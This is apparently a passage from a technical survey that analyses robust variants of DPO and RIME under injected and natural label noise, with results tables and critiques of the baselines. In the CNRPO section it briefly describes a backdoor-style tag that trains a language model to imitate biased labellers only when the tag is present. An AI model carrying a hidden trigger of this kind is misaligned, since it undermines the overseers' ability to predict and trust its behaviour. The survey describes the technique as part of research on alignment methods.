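| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

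With no added noise, plain DPO beat all three versions of DPO-PRO according to the judge, but DPO-PRO scored higher on the reward model at the two smaller values of $\rho$. At $\alpha=0.3$, DPO beat all three versions on both measures. The paper's text nevertheless states that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level on the reward-model metrics.

DPO-PRO came out ahead on both measures only at $\alpha=0.6$. At that rate the majority label is wrong on every pair, so a method does well by learning little from the data. Every soft label also lies between 0.4 and 0.6, inside the band where DPO-PRO with $\rho=0.1$ sets the gap to zero, so its loss is lowest if the model doesn't change at all. Even at $\alpha=0.3$, DPO-PRO with the same $\rho$ learns only from pairs whose clean preference is stronger than about 88%.

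In a second test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote reward functions for deciding which mothers in an Indian health programme should get a call from a health worker. An AI judge compared the outcomes, and ten queries per pair supplied the soft labels. With no added noise, DPO had a win rate of 55.0%, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. At $\alpha=0.3$ the order reversed, with win rates of 45.0%, 54.8% and 63.9%. DPO-PRO gained nearly 29 points when the labels got worse. The method is unlikely to explain this gain, which suggests that the scores vary a lot from run to run.

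The Dr. DPO baseline is also in doubt. Kim and colleagues' appendix prints the Dr. DPO loss with the opposite sign, as $\beta'\log\mathbb E[\exp(\ell/\beta')]$, which raises the weight of high-loss pairs. We would need their code to tell which version they ran.

### The Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein versions

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) address changes in the user population, not label noise. They consider a model trained on the preferences of one group of users and deployed to another, whose tastes differ by region, language or time. By contrast, they describe Dr. DPO as a response to corrupted data.

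KLDPO, the Kullback–Leibler version, lets the adversary reweight whole comparisons, with weights proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$ (the last column of the four-pair table). Giving high-loss comparisons more weight makes sense if the high loss comes from a minority taste that will be common after deployment. But a misclick can also produce a high loss, and KLDPO then trains hardest on the misclick.

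WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another. The adversary can therefore alter the examples themselves instead of only reweighting them. Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a language model, so Xu, Vemuri and colleagues add a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Text consists of discrete tokens, so they take the gradient at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. The penalty makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the text, but it doesn't account for reversed labels. Because the gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$, the penalty tends to be largest where the label conflicts with the model's prediction.

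In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the test preferences towards anger. DPO did best when the shift was small but fell behind both robust methods as it grew. In another, they trained Llama models on preferences from a reward model and tested them on general benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO with $\tau=0.01$ raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multi-step reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. None of these experiments added wrong labels, so they provide no evidence about noise.

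A developer may face both errors in the training labels and a later change in the population. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, warn that sets based on reweighting can amplify outliers. Their algorithm handles the two problems separately, first estimating what the clean data would have contributed and then guarding against a shift from that estimate. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data is corrupt, the error in the robust loss is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers models that are linear in known features, which excludes a fully trained language model.

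### Choosing the size of the set

In principle the set should be just large enough to include the distribution that matters, either the clean data or the future population, but the developer has seen neither. Even when the set includes the right distribution, the model can still fit a different one. In the example with a clean probability of 0.90 and a soft label of 0.74, DPO-PRO's set includes 0.90 once $\rho$ reaches 0.133. At that size the adversary picks the other end of the range, so the fitted probability is 0.58.

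Developers choose the temperature by trying a few values. Wu and colleagues recommend $\beta'=1$ and found that the best value fell as they flipped more labels. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues used values of $\tau$ from 0.005 to 0.1, but the effect of a given $\tau$ depends on the scale of the losses. Their Llama runs used $\beta=0.01$, which keeps margins small. With $\tau=0.1$, a pair with a margin of 0 gets 1.6 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 0.1. With $\tau=0.005$, it gets about 17,000 times the weight, so a few comparisons can dominate a batch. Dr. DPO and KLDPO both fix the temperature instead of the size of the set, so the size changes as the losses spread out during training.

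If the set of distributions is too large, the model is trained against distributions that will never occur, and Blanchet and colleagues call the resulting estimators over-conservative. Robustness can also require more data. For models that are linear in known features, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that the estimation error of both their methods shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times, though they leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap. For KLDPO, the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

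In DPO-PRO's experiments, raising $\rho$ from 0.008 to 0.1 lowered the win rate, measured by reward-model score, by 5.4 points with no added noise and by 0.7 points at $\alpha=0.3$. At $\alpha=0.6$, where most of the labels were wrong, it raised the win rate by 2.0 points.

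## Which methods hold up when uneven noise is added on purpose?

Most experiments with injected noise flip every label with the same probability. These include the robustness tests in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, the main ones in *PLC-DPO*, and those in *TUR-DPO* (2026), which introduces a version of DPO that weights comparisons by uncertainty. Uniform flips can't show how a method performs when errors concentrate on certain kinds of comparison. The few experiments that add uneven noise suggest that a method does well when the errors follow the pattern it was designed for. Under uneven noise, a method built for uniform noise can do worse than no correction.

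### How Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO, which predicts a flip probability for each pair, on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses differ much more clearly. They added the flips in three steps:

1. They set up a logistic model with random starting values that computes a flip probability from response length, text probability and reward margin. FA-DPO uses the same kinds of feature.
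2. They adjusted this model until the desired share of pairs, from 10% to 40%, had a flip probability of at least 0.8.
3. They reversed the labels on those pairs and left all the others alone.

The threshold removes the randomness, although Xu and colleagues describe it as a way to control it. A pair at 0.81 always has its label reversed and a pair at 0.79 never does, so the true flip probability is 1 for some kinds of pair and 0 for the rest.

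For UltraFeedback, pairs whose quality scores differed by 0.5 or less were first dropped, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. This removed many near ties, where flips are hardest to detect.

They did handicap FA-DPO in one way, by limiting its flip model to the length features so that it wouldn't exactly match the process that created the flips. The handicap is probably mild, because the text-probability features partly measure length anyway.

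### FA-DPO's results at 20% and 40% flips

Accuracy is the share of uncorrupted test pairs for which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher implicit reward. For win rates, a judge compared each trained model's answers to 1,000 prompts with those of the same model before preference training. The judge was DeepSeek-V3 for Pythia-1B and GPT-4o for the two larger models. Each cell gives accuracy, then win rate, in per cent.

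| Model and data | Flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6 / 56.4 | 59.0 / 66.1 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 58.9 / 65.6 | 69.8 / 66.9 |
| | 40% | 51.9 / 64.4 | 53.9 / 67.1 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 54.1 / 67.3 | 70.8 / 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 20% | 83.5 / 30.0 | 82.5 / 62.3 | 87.8 / 53.6 | 82.9 / 54.3 | 98.1 / 82.9 |
| | 40% | 58.6 / 26.9 | 60.9 / 49.1 | 56.8 / 54.1 | 62.0 / 49.2 | 98.8 / 78.6 |
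| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 73.9 / 62.9 | 75.2 / 64.5 | 74.0 / 59.8 | 75.8 / 62.8 | 78.8 / 65.1 |
| | 40% | 65.0 / 56.1 | 65.7 / 56.1 | 64.0 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 50.3 | 78.9 / 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 71.4 / 45.8 | 73.0 / 47.8 | 72.0 / 44.8 | 74.0 / 54.3 | 78.1 / 61.4 |
| | 40% | 62.1 / 35.4 | 63.2 / 34.6 | 63.1 / 36.7 | 64.4 / 36.4 | 78.5 / 59.0 |

FA-DPO scored highest on both measures in every row. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 54.1%, little better than guessing, for the next best method, ROPO.

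Pythia-1B's win rates on UltraFeedback are harder to interpret. DPO's win rate rose from 56.4% to 64.4% as the flip rate doubled, even though its accuracy fell almost to chance. This may be partly because the judge was told to give harmlessness the highest priority, which may not be the main basis for UltraFeedback's labels.

### Why doubling the flips did FA-DPO no harm

FA-DPO was at least as accurate with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%. The flips depended on features of the pairs. Once FA-DPO has learnt which features mark the flipped pairs, hardly any noise is left, because reversing a label that is certain to be wrong recovers the clean label. Random flips can't be identified this way, and learning from them takes far more data at 40% than at 20%.

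cDPO and rDPO can't make this correction, because they keep the order that most labels favour, and on the marked pairs every label favours the wrong response. ROPO can weaken or drop these labels but not reverse them.

The accuracies on HH_Golden suggest that the other methods learnt the labels they were given, including the wrong ones. Without added flips, DPO ranked 98.9% of test pairs correctly. A model that learnt the corrupted labels equally well would score about 79% at a 20% flip rate and 60% at 40%, assuming the same features mark the same share of test pairs. DPO scored 83.5% and 58.6%, and cDPO 82.5% and 60.9%. Random flips at these rates would still have left most labels correct on every kind of pair.

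The size of FA-DPO's lead is therefore better evidence of how it handles this kind of noise than of how it handles label errors in general. People who find long answers tiring make more mistakes on them but still judge some correctly. Xu and colleagues did not test flips that depended on something unrelated to FA-DPO's features, such as the subject of the prompt.

The paper's theorems don't rule out the alternating updates settling on a wrong combination of preferences and flip probabilities, but this did not happen in the experiment. The predicted flip probabilities were clearly higher for flipped pairs than for the others. This result depended on the warm-up. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with a warm-up and between 77% and 85% without one.

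### CNRPO learns a known bias from examples

Afzali and colleagues added a different kind of uneven noise, in which the errors favour one type of response, such as the longer or the more harmful one. A flip probability can't represent this kind of noise. Their method, CNRPO (content-aware noise-resilient preference optimization), can be used without knowing how common these errors are, but it needs an auxiliary dataset for each bias, in which that bias is much stronger than in the main data.

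In the first of two training stages, the language model learns from the auxiliary data with DPO, and every prompt carries a special tag, such as one that asks for longer output. The idea comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker teaches a model to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears. The model imitates the biased labellers when the tag is present and should behave normally otherwise.

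The second stage uses the main data. Write $h_\theta$ for the log-probability that the model gives the labelled winner minus the log-probability it gives the loser. Let $h_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference for the reference model, and $h_{\text{bias}}$ the difference for the model in training when the prompt carries the tag. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c\,h_\theta-\beta\,h_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\,h_{\text{bias}}\big)$$

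where the developer sets $c$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$, and training treats $h_{\text{bias}}$ as a constant. The last term works like a target margin of $-\alpha h_{\text{bias}}$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.45, as in the length experiments, and the other two terms cancel. If the tagged model favours the winner with $h_{\text{bias}}=4$, the bias already explains the label, and its gradient weight drops from 0.50 to 0.14. If the label goes against the bias, so that $h_{\text{bias}}=-4$, the weight rises to 0.86.

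Afzali and colleagues assume that the auxiliary labels mix the bias with the preference the developer wants, so the tagged model learns some of both. Counteracting that model can therefore remove part of the wanted preference too.

Llama-2-7B was trained on UltraFeedback with 30% or 50% length-biased labels. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 150 prompts with those of the starting model.

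| Method | Win rate, 30% biased | Average tokens | Win rate, 50% biased | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 35.5% | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2% | 372 | 43.3% | 426 |
| cDPO | 33.5% | 366 | 29.4% | 361 |
| rDPO | 57.0% | 450 | 58.3% | 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 | 46.2% | 352 |

rDPO had a higher win rate than CNRPO both times. With 30% biased labels, the gap of 8 points amounts to about 12 prompts. rDPO also gave the longest answers on average and CNRPO the shortest, so rDPO's lead may partly reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers. The cDPO results are doubtful because the appendix prints the cDPO loss with its two weights swapped, which would train the model on reversed labels. Checking whether the experiment used that formula would require the code.

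CNRPO did better against harmfulness. Afzali and colleagues reversed 5%, 10% or 15% of the labels, using pairs from a set about harmful requests, and scored the answers with a reward model, where higher scores mean more harm. CNRPO scored 2.54, 2.72 and 2.94, while the best of the other methods scored 3.34, 3.21 and 3.28. With both biases present, CNRPO again had the lowest harm score and the shortest answers. However, a reward model, apparently the same one, also picked the examples of harmful bias for the auxiliary data, so CNRPO trained against what the test measured.

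This comparison favours CNRPO, much as the earlier one favours FA-DPO, because CNRPO received thousands of examples of the bias and the other methods received none. Afzali and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not have such examples or know which biases their data contain.

### RIME under noise it was not built for

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) learns rewards from comparisons of short clips of simulated robots. It is designed mainly for noise that flips every label with equal probability. It drops a comparison when the reward model's loss on the label exceeds a threshold, but reverses the label instead when the model gives it a probability below 0.001.

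The threshold comes from a theorem that assumes the model gives every correct label a high probability. If correct labels always get at least 90%, wrong ones get at most 10%, so their loss is at least 2.3. But when the model scores a pair as a tie, the right and wrong labels both have a loss of 0.69, so the filter keeps either one.

Li and colleagues tested RIME on three simulated bodies, called HalfCheetah, Walker and Quadruped. An artificial teacher always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and they then corrupted between 10% and 40% of its labels in several ways:

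- Similarity noise falls on pairs of clips that resemble each other, either in the raw recordings or in compressed versions from a neural network.
- Feature-size noise depends on how much the clips differ in the size of some feature, such as the torque at the robot's joints.
- Margin-dependent noise reverses the labels on the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the closest returns, so its targets change during training.
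- Hybrid noise ranks pairs by a mixture of predicted closeness and either similarity or feature size.

The printed formula for feature-size noise violates the paper's requirement that the noise be symmetric, because it can give a pair a flip probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other.

The table compares uniform and margin-dependent noise at a rate of 30%. Each number is the return, the total true reward a robot earned, averaged over five runs. RIME builds on PEBBLE, and RUNE and SURF are related methods. None of these three is designed to remove noise.

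| Method | HalfCheetah, uniform | Margin | Walker, uniform | Margin | Quadruped, uniform | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 473 | 182 | 363 | 498 | 313 | 195 |
| PEBBLE | 466 | 322 | 535 | 280 | 130 | 146 |
| RUNE | 456 | 413 | 406 | 182 | 139 | 109 |
| SURF | 201 | 213 | 93 | 195 | 105 | 148 |

On HalfCheetah, RIME's return was 473 with uniform noise and 182 with margin-dependent noise, well below the return of PEBBLE, which does no filtering. On Walker, RIME did better with margin-dependent noise than with uniform noise, while PEBBLE and RUNE did much worse. But RIME's two Walker results have standard deviations of 177 and 130 across runs, about as large as the difference between them.

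Tests of RIME covered eight types of uneven noise at four rates each, giving 32 cases per task. RIME performed worse than it did under uniform noise in 30 of these cases on HalfCheetah, 24 on Quadruped and 11 on Walker. One type, an adversarial one, deliberately places errors where RIME's filter should miss them, but even this did less damage than uniform noise on Walker. On three robot-arm tasks, uneven noise did more damage than uniform noise in about four fifths of cases.

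Hybrid noise was often the most harmful. However, Li and colleagues tried several mixing weights for the feature-size hybrid and kept the "optimum" one for each body and noise rate. If "optimum" means most damaging, the hybrid had an advantage over noise types with nothing to tune.

### How often RIME failed to come first

Li and colleagues report that RIME was not consistently the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so by that standard RIME did better than average on Walker and Quadruped but worse on HalfCheetah.

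The final returns in the appendix also give lower figures. Excluding cases with uniform or adversarial noise, RIME missed first place in 24 of 28 cases on HalfCheetah (86%), 13 of 28 on Walker (46%) and 8 of 28 on Quadruped (29%). RIME's filter clearly failed on HalfCheetah, but these results don't support avoiding it in every environment.

Knowing the noise pattern helped a great deal. For similarity noise on Walker, Li and colleagues added a step to RIME that ignored the most similar pairs. When they knew what share of the labels was wrong and discarded that share of the pairs, the modified version beat ordinary RIME at every noise rate. Keeping only the least similar half of the pairs, without knowing the rate, still helped when 30% or 40% of the labels were wrong. Li and colleagues say that assuming the pattern is known is a strict assumption.

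### When a 46% error rate did little damage

In one experiment from the same study, uneven errors did far less harm than uniform ones. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, as the teacher for CartPole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The model had to choose which of two images showed the more upright pole. It was wrong 45.8% of the time, close to guessing. The learner trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained with uniform noise at the same rate.

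Li and colleagues attribute this to which pairs were mislabeled. Most of the wrong labels were on pairs of similar images, such as one pole leaning slightly left and another leaning slightly right. The true rewards of these images are nearly equal, so ranking them wrongly hardly changes the learned reward. Margin-dependent noise also affects close pairs, but closeness is measured by the reward model's current scores, and early in training the true returns of those pairs may be far apart.

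Labels with a high overall error rate can still carry a lot of information. Suppose a teacher guesses at random on nine pairs in ten and makes 8% errors on the rest. Its overall error rate is also 45.8%. By the rule that the data needed grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, its labels carry about ten times as much information as the same number of labels with uniform errors. Li and colleagues show examples of the errors but don't report separate error rates for similar and dissimilar images, so we don't know how the errors are split between them.

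The advantage disappeared with better teachers. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model had a 7.0% error rate and led to a return of −158, compared with −22 for uniform noise at the same rate. The 72-billion-parameter version had a 0.8% error rate and led to a return of −46, compared with −23 for uniform noise. Li and colleagues ran only one seed for these larger teachers. In a harder task, where a robot arm had to push a football into a goal, no learner succeeded with any of the teachers or with uniform noise at the same rates.

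### What injected noise can and cannot show

When experimenters add the errors themselves, they know which labels are wrong, so they can check whether a method finds them. They can also change the pattern of errors while holding the rate fixed. Such tests show that FA-DPO can recover a flip pattern that depends on length, at least when the pattern is sharp. They also show that two datasets with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage, so a method that passes a test with random flips may still fail on other errors.

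Experiments with injected noise can't show which pattern the errors in real labels follow. *DeDPO* (2026), which trains image generators partly on labels from an AI annotator, reports that this annotator departs from human preferences in identifiable patterns rather than at random. This finding is a reason to test uneven noise, but it doesn't show that real errors depend on length, or that labels go from never being wrong to always being wrong at a threshold.

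Experimenters could at least measure how realistic their noise is. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) does this for ordinary classification. It measures how much the error probabilities vary between examples of the same class, where zero means they depend only on the class. It also compares the injected noise with human annotators' uncertainty. The flip probabilities that Xu and colleagues used are all 0 or 1, so they vary about as much as they can, but nobody has compared the resulting flips with human mistakes.

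Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with both artificial and human labellers. One artificial teacher gives most weight to the end of each clip, which is a form of uneven noise. With its labels, RIME matched or beat two rival methods on all four tasks. They also asked five students with no background in robotics to label 100 pairs of clips for a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. Cheng and colleagues report that RIME still learnt to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The human test covered a single task with very few labels, and they caution that artificial noise may differ from the errors people make.

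## Do these methods beat a uniform correction on naturally noisy data?

Developers who train on labels as collected don't know how many are wrong or which ones, so it matters to them whether a correction that varies between comparisons beats one that uses a single flip rate. The results so far are mixed, and none of the experiments below meets all the conditions of a fair test.

### What a fair test needs

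The training data should contain only the errors annotators made, with no flipped labels added. Ideally the annotators should be people, since an AI annotator's mistakes may follow different patterns.

The baseline should be cDPO or rDPO with a tuned flip rate. Both losses reduce to DPO when the rate is zero, so tuning over a set of rates that includes zero should never produce a model clearly worse than DPO. If a published cDPO or rDPO model does much worse than DPO on unaltered data, its rate was probably too high. In that case the fairer uniform baseline is whichever of DPO, cDPO and rDPO did best, although picking the best after seeing the results favours the baseline slightly.

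Tuning the rate needs care because held-out labels contain the same noise as the training labels. With plenty of data, the DPO loss on held-out labels is lowest when the model predicts the observed probability $q$, so tuning on that loss favours no correction even when many labels are flipped. Ranking accuracy is a safer guide because uniform flips don't change which response is preferred in most labels.

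Each method should also get the same amount of computation and the same number of tuning attempts. Several training seeds are necessary because two runs of the same method can differ by more than the gains papers report.

The last requirement is a judge that doesn't share the labels' biases. If an AI annotator and the judge both favoured long answers, a model that learnt to write at length would win, and a correction that removed the bias would seem to have failed.

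### FA-DPO without added flips

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and HH_Golden without flipping any labels. FA-DPO used all six of its features here, but only the length features in the tests with injected flips. Win rates are against the same model before preference training.

| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
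|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 67.00% | 98.9% | 87.00% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 66.65% | 99.2% | 88.35% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 65.60% | 96.8% | 77.30% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 66.80% | 98.8% | 70.50% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 66.85% | 99.6% | 88.70% |

On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than ROPO, the next best method, and 2.9 points more accurate than rDPO, but its win rate was slightly below DPO's. On HH_Golden, its win rate was 0.35 points above cDPO's. With 1,000 prompts and ties counting half, the two win-rate differences amount to 1.5 and 3.5 prompts, far too few to show which method is better.

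The accuracy gain is more interesting but still uncertain. The test set has about 1,400 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Xu and colleagues averaged five runs, but each run drew a new sample of test pairs without retraining the model, so the average doesn't measure variation between training seeds. As in the tests with injected flips, the test set left out many near ties.

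Accuracy here means agreement with labels from the same source as the training labels, so a model that learnt the annotator's biases would score well. FA-DPO may have made the model better at predicting UltraFeedback's labels without improving the answers it writes, which would fit the flat win rate.

The uniform baselines also look poorly tuned. Xu and colleagues give no flip rate for cDPO or rDPO, but rDPO's win rate on HH_Golden was almost 10 points below DPO's. A flip rate of zero would have closed that gap, because it makes rDPO identical to DPO. They tested the two larger models only with added flips.

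### PLC-DPO on four datasets

*PLC-DPO* reports a much larger comparison, covering 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each number below is the average win rate against DPO trained on the same data, as judged by the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, so 50% means no improvement over DPO.

| Method | UltraFeedback (21) | HH_Golden (15) | Nectar-60k (14) | ORPO-mix-40k (7) | All 57 |
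|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% |

PLC-DPO has the highest overall average, 5.0 points above rDPO. rDPO did well only on HH_Golden, where it beat PLC-DPO. On the other three datasets it fell below DPO, and without HH_Golden its average is 47.1%, compared with 55.6% for PLC-DPO. The overall average also gives more weight to datasets with more combinations. If all four datasets count equally, PLC-DPO's lead over rDPO shrinks to about 3.5 points.

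The 57 results are not fully independent because they come from only ten trained models per method, one for each pairing of a dataset with a base model. Each model supplied between three and seven results, so a single lucky or unlucky training run can affect several of them.

PLC-DPO matched DPO on Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k. A uniform correction can always fall back to DPO, so these results are no evidence that PLC-DPO beats one. The case for PLC-DPO depends on its results on UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, and it is doubtful that label correction explains either result.

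HH_Golden takes prompts from the HH-RLHF dialogues and replaces the preferred responses with better ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, DPO ranked 98.9% of the dataset's test pairs correctly, so labels that break the general pattern must be rare. With so few labels to correct, a 24-point lead over DPO probably has another cause. The Mistral results suggest that DPO training had damaged the model's answers to HH-RLHF prompts and that PLC-DPO and rDPO avoided the damage. On these prompts, PLC-DPO beat the DPO model 99.4% of the time and rDPO beat it 98.9%, while RE-PO, Dr. DPO and γ-PO stayed near 50%.

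On UltraFeedback, methods that don't correct labels also beat DPO. The baseline RSO, for example, uses rejection sampling to improve preference training and doesn't change which response is labeled as preferred. With Qwen2.5-7B, RSO averaged 58.1% across the seven benchmarks, ROPO 59.3% and PLC-DPO 63.3%. With the smaller Phi-2, RSO averaged 57.3%, ROPO 60.0% and PLC-DPO 59.4%. Much of the gain over DPO may therefore come from changes to training that would help even if every label were right.

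The 57 combinations don't include cDPO, but a separate test on UltraFeedback does. In that test, cDPO averaged between 45% and 47% against DPO with each of the three models, so its assumed noise rate was probably also set too high for this data.

*PLC-DPO* does better with equal computation. All methods made one pass through the data with the same optimiser and number of trainable parameters, and PLC-DPO took no longer to train than DPO. Its result also doesn't depend on one favourable setting. In 24 runs that each changed one setting, its average win rate ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%, compared with 58.3% at the default settings. The baselines used settings from their own papers, with no comparable search.

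### Which loss is behind the rDPO results?

The name rDPO can refer to at least two losses besides the rating-based method described earlier. In its related work, *PLC-DPO* cites Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, whose loss corrects for uniform flips. In its list of baselines, it uses the name for the method in a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. That method discourages a model from earning reward through length alone and has no flip rate.

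The appendix on baseline settings doesn't resolve the conflict. It states that Dr. DPO, ROPO, γ-PO and RE-PO follow their official descriptions, but it gives no formula or flip rate for rDPO and doesn't describe any tuning. Elsewhere the paper includes rDPO among its "robust objectives", which fits the flip correction, but its list of baselines doesn't include rDPO in the group designed for noisy preferences.

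The results with randomly flipped labels add to the doubt. *PLC-DPO* flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in two datasets and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. The table gives the average win rate on three benchmarks against DPO trained on the same altered labels.

| Training labels | rDPO | Dr. DPO | γ-PO | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar-60k, 0% flipped | 48.3% | 46.2% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 25.9% | 50.0% |
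| Nectar-60k, 20% flipped | 44.4% | 51.8% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Nectar-60k, 30% flipped | 48.1% | 54.3% | 50.3% | 55.1% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| ORPO-mix-40k, 0% flipped | 50.0% | 50.8% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| ORPO-mix-40k, 20% flipped | 40.2% | 50.6% | 48.6% | 49.4% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| ORPO-mix-40k, 30% flipped | 41.5% | 51.9% | 51.1% | 49.8% | 68.7% | 69.5% |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO loss assumes uniform flips, yet the rDPO model did worse than DPO in all four tests with flips. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, however, an rDPO model that used the true rate of added flips did better than DPO every time.

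The losing rDPO models could be the result of Park and colleagues' loss function, a badly chosen flip rate, or the instability of rDPO's ever-present upward push. Without the code, we can't tell which. So the rDPO results can't serve as the tuned uniform baseline, and PLC-DPO's 5.0-point lead over rDPO doesn't establish an advantage over uniform correction.

### What the random flips suggest about the original labels

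In the table of random flips, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO rose on both datasets from about 50% with no added flips to about 70% with 30% of the labels flipped. If the original labels had contained many random flips, PLC-DPO would probably have beaten DPO before any were added, so such errors seem to be uncommon in these two datasets. The datasets could still contain consistent biases, which a method that relies on the model's own margins would miss.

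ROPO's results show the risk of correcting labels that are mostly right. On Nectar-60k, its win rate was 69.3% with 30% of labels flipped, but only 25.9% with none flipped. In the larger comparison, its win rate on one benchmark was as low as 12.7%.

A second set of flip tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared every model with DPO trained on the unaltered labels. With 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's win rates on the 80 Vicuna prompts were 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9%. ROPO's were 55.6%, 55.0%, 65.0% and 56.9%, and rDPO's were 49.4%, 46.9%, 35.0% and 26.9%. PLC-DPO led at every flip rate, but more label errors should not improve a model, so the jump at 20% suggests how much results vary with so few prompts.

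### Training on human dialogue labels

The four datasets in the main comparison represent human labelling errors poorly. AI models labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar-60k, newer responses replaced the preferred ones in HH_Golden, and ORPO-mix-40k is a community mixture. *PLC-DPO* also reports a separate experiment on the original HH-RLHF dialogues, which people labelled. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on these dialogues, the average win rate against DPO was 56.5% for PLC-DPO, 53.1% for ROPO, 52.0% for rDPO and 46.7% for RE-PO.

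These averages may not cover the same benchmarks. The same table includes results for Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, which have detailed scores available. For those two datasets, PLC-DPO's figures match its average over three benchmarks, while the other methods' figures match their averages over all seven. On ORPO-mix-40k, for example, the table gives PLC-DPO 50.9%, but its seven-benchmark average is 50.2%. The table may mix averages for HH-RLHF in the same way, but the detailed scores needed to check this are missing.

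Many of the preferred responses in the old dialogues are also worse than what the model could already write, so even a correct label can teach it to give a poor answer. Every method eventually got worse during training. About 45% of the way through, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 87.8% on prompts from the dataset, while the baselines had between 62.0% and 73.8%. PLC-DPO was also the only method whose best checkpoint scored higher than the starting model on these prompts. It may have taken longer to get worse because it corrected wrong labels, or because its weaker updates moved the model more slowly towards poor responses.

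### How much the judge and the seed matter

The same reward model judged all 57 comparisons. As a check, *PLC-DPO* had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare some of the Qwen2.5-7B answers. On AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO fell from 61.4% with the reward model to 56.8% with Claude. On Vicuna it fell from 76.9% to 61.3%. Claude judged only 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, which could explain part of the first drop, but both judges used all 80 Vicuna prompts.

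PLC-DPO still beat DPO with Claude as the judge, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the gain. On AlpacaEval 2, however, ROPO scored 56.5%, which differs from PLC-DPO's result by half a prompt. rDPO scored 51.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 48.8% on Vicuna.

*PLC-DPO* also repeated the UltraFeedback training with three seeds and compared each model with the DPO model from one of those seeds. The table gives the average and standard deviation across seeds.

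| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6% ± 2.7 | 46.9% ± 3.1 | 41.3% ± 7.8 |
| ROPO | 58.1% ± 0.9 | 55.8% ± 0.5 | 58.5% ± 2.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 59.4% ± 1.5 | 54.8% ± 1.6 | 66.3% ± 7.0 |

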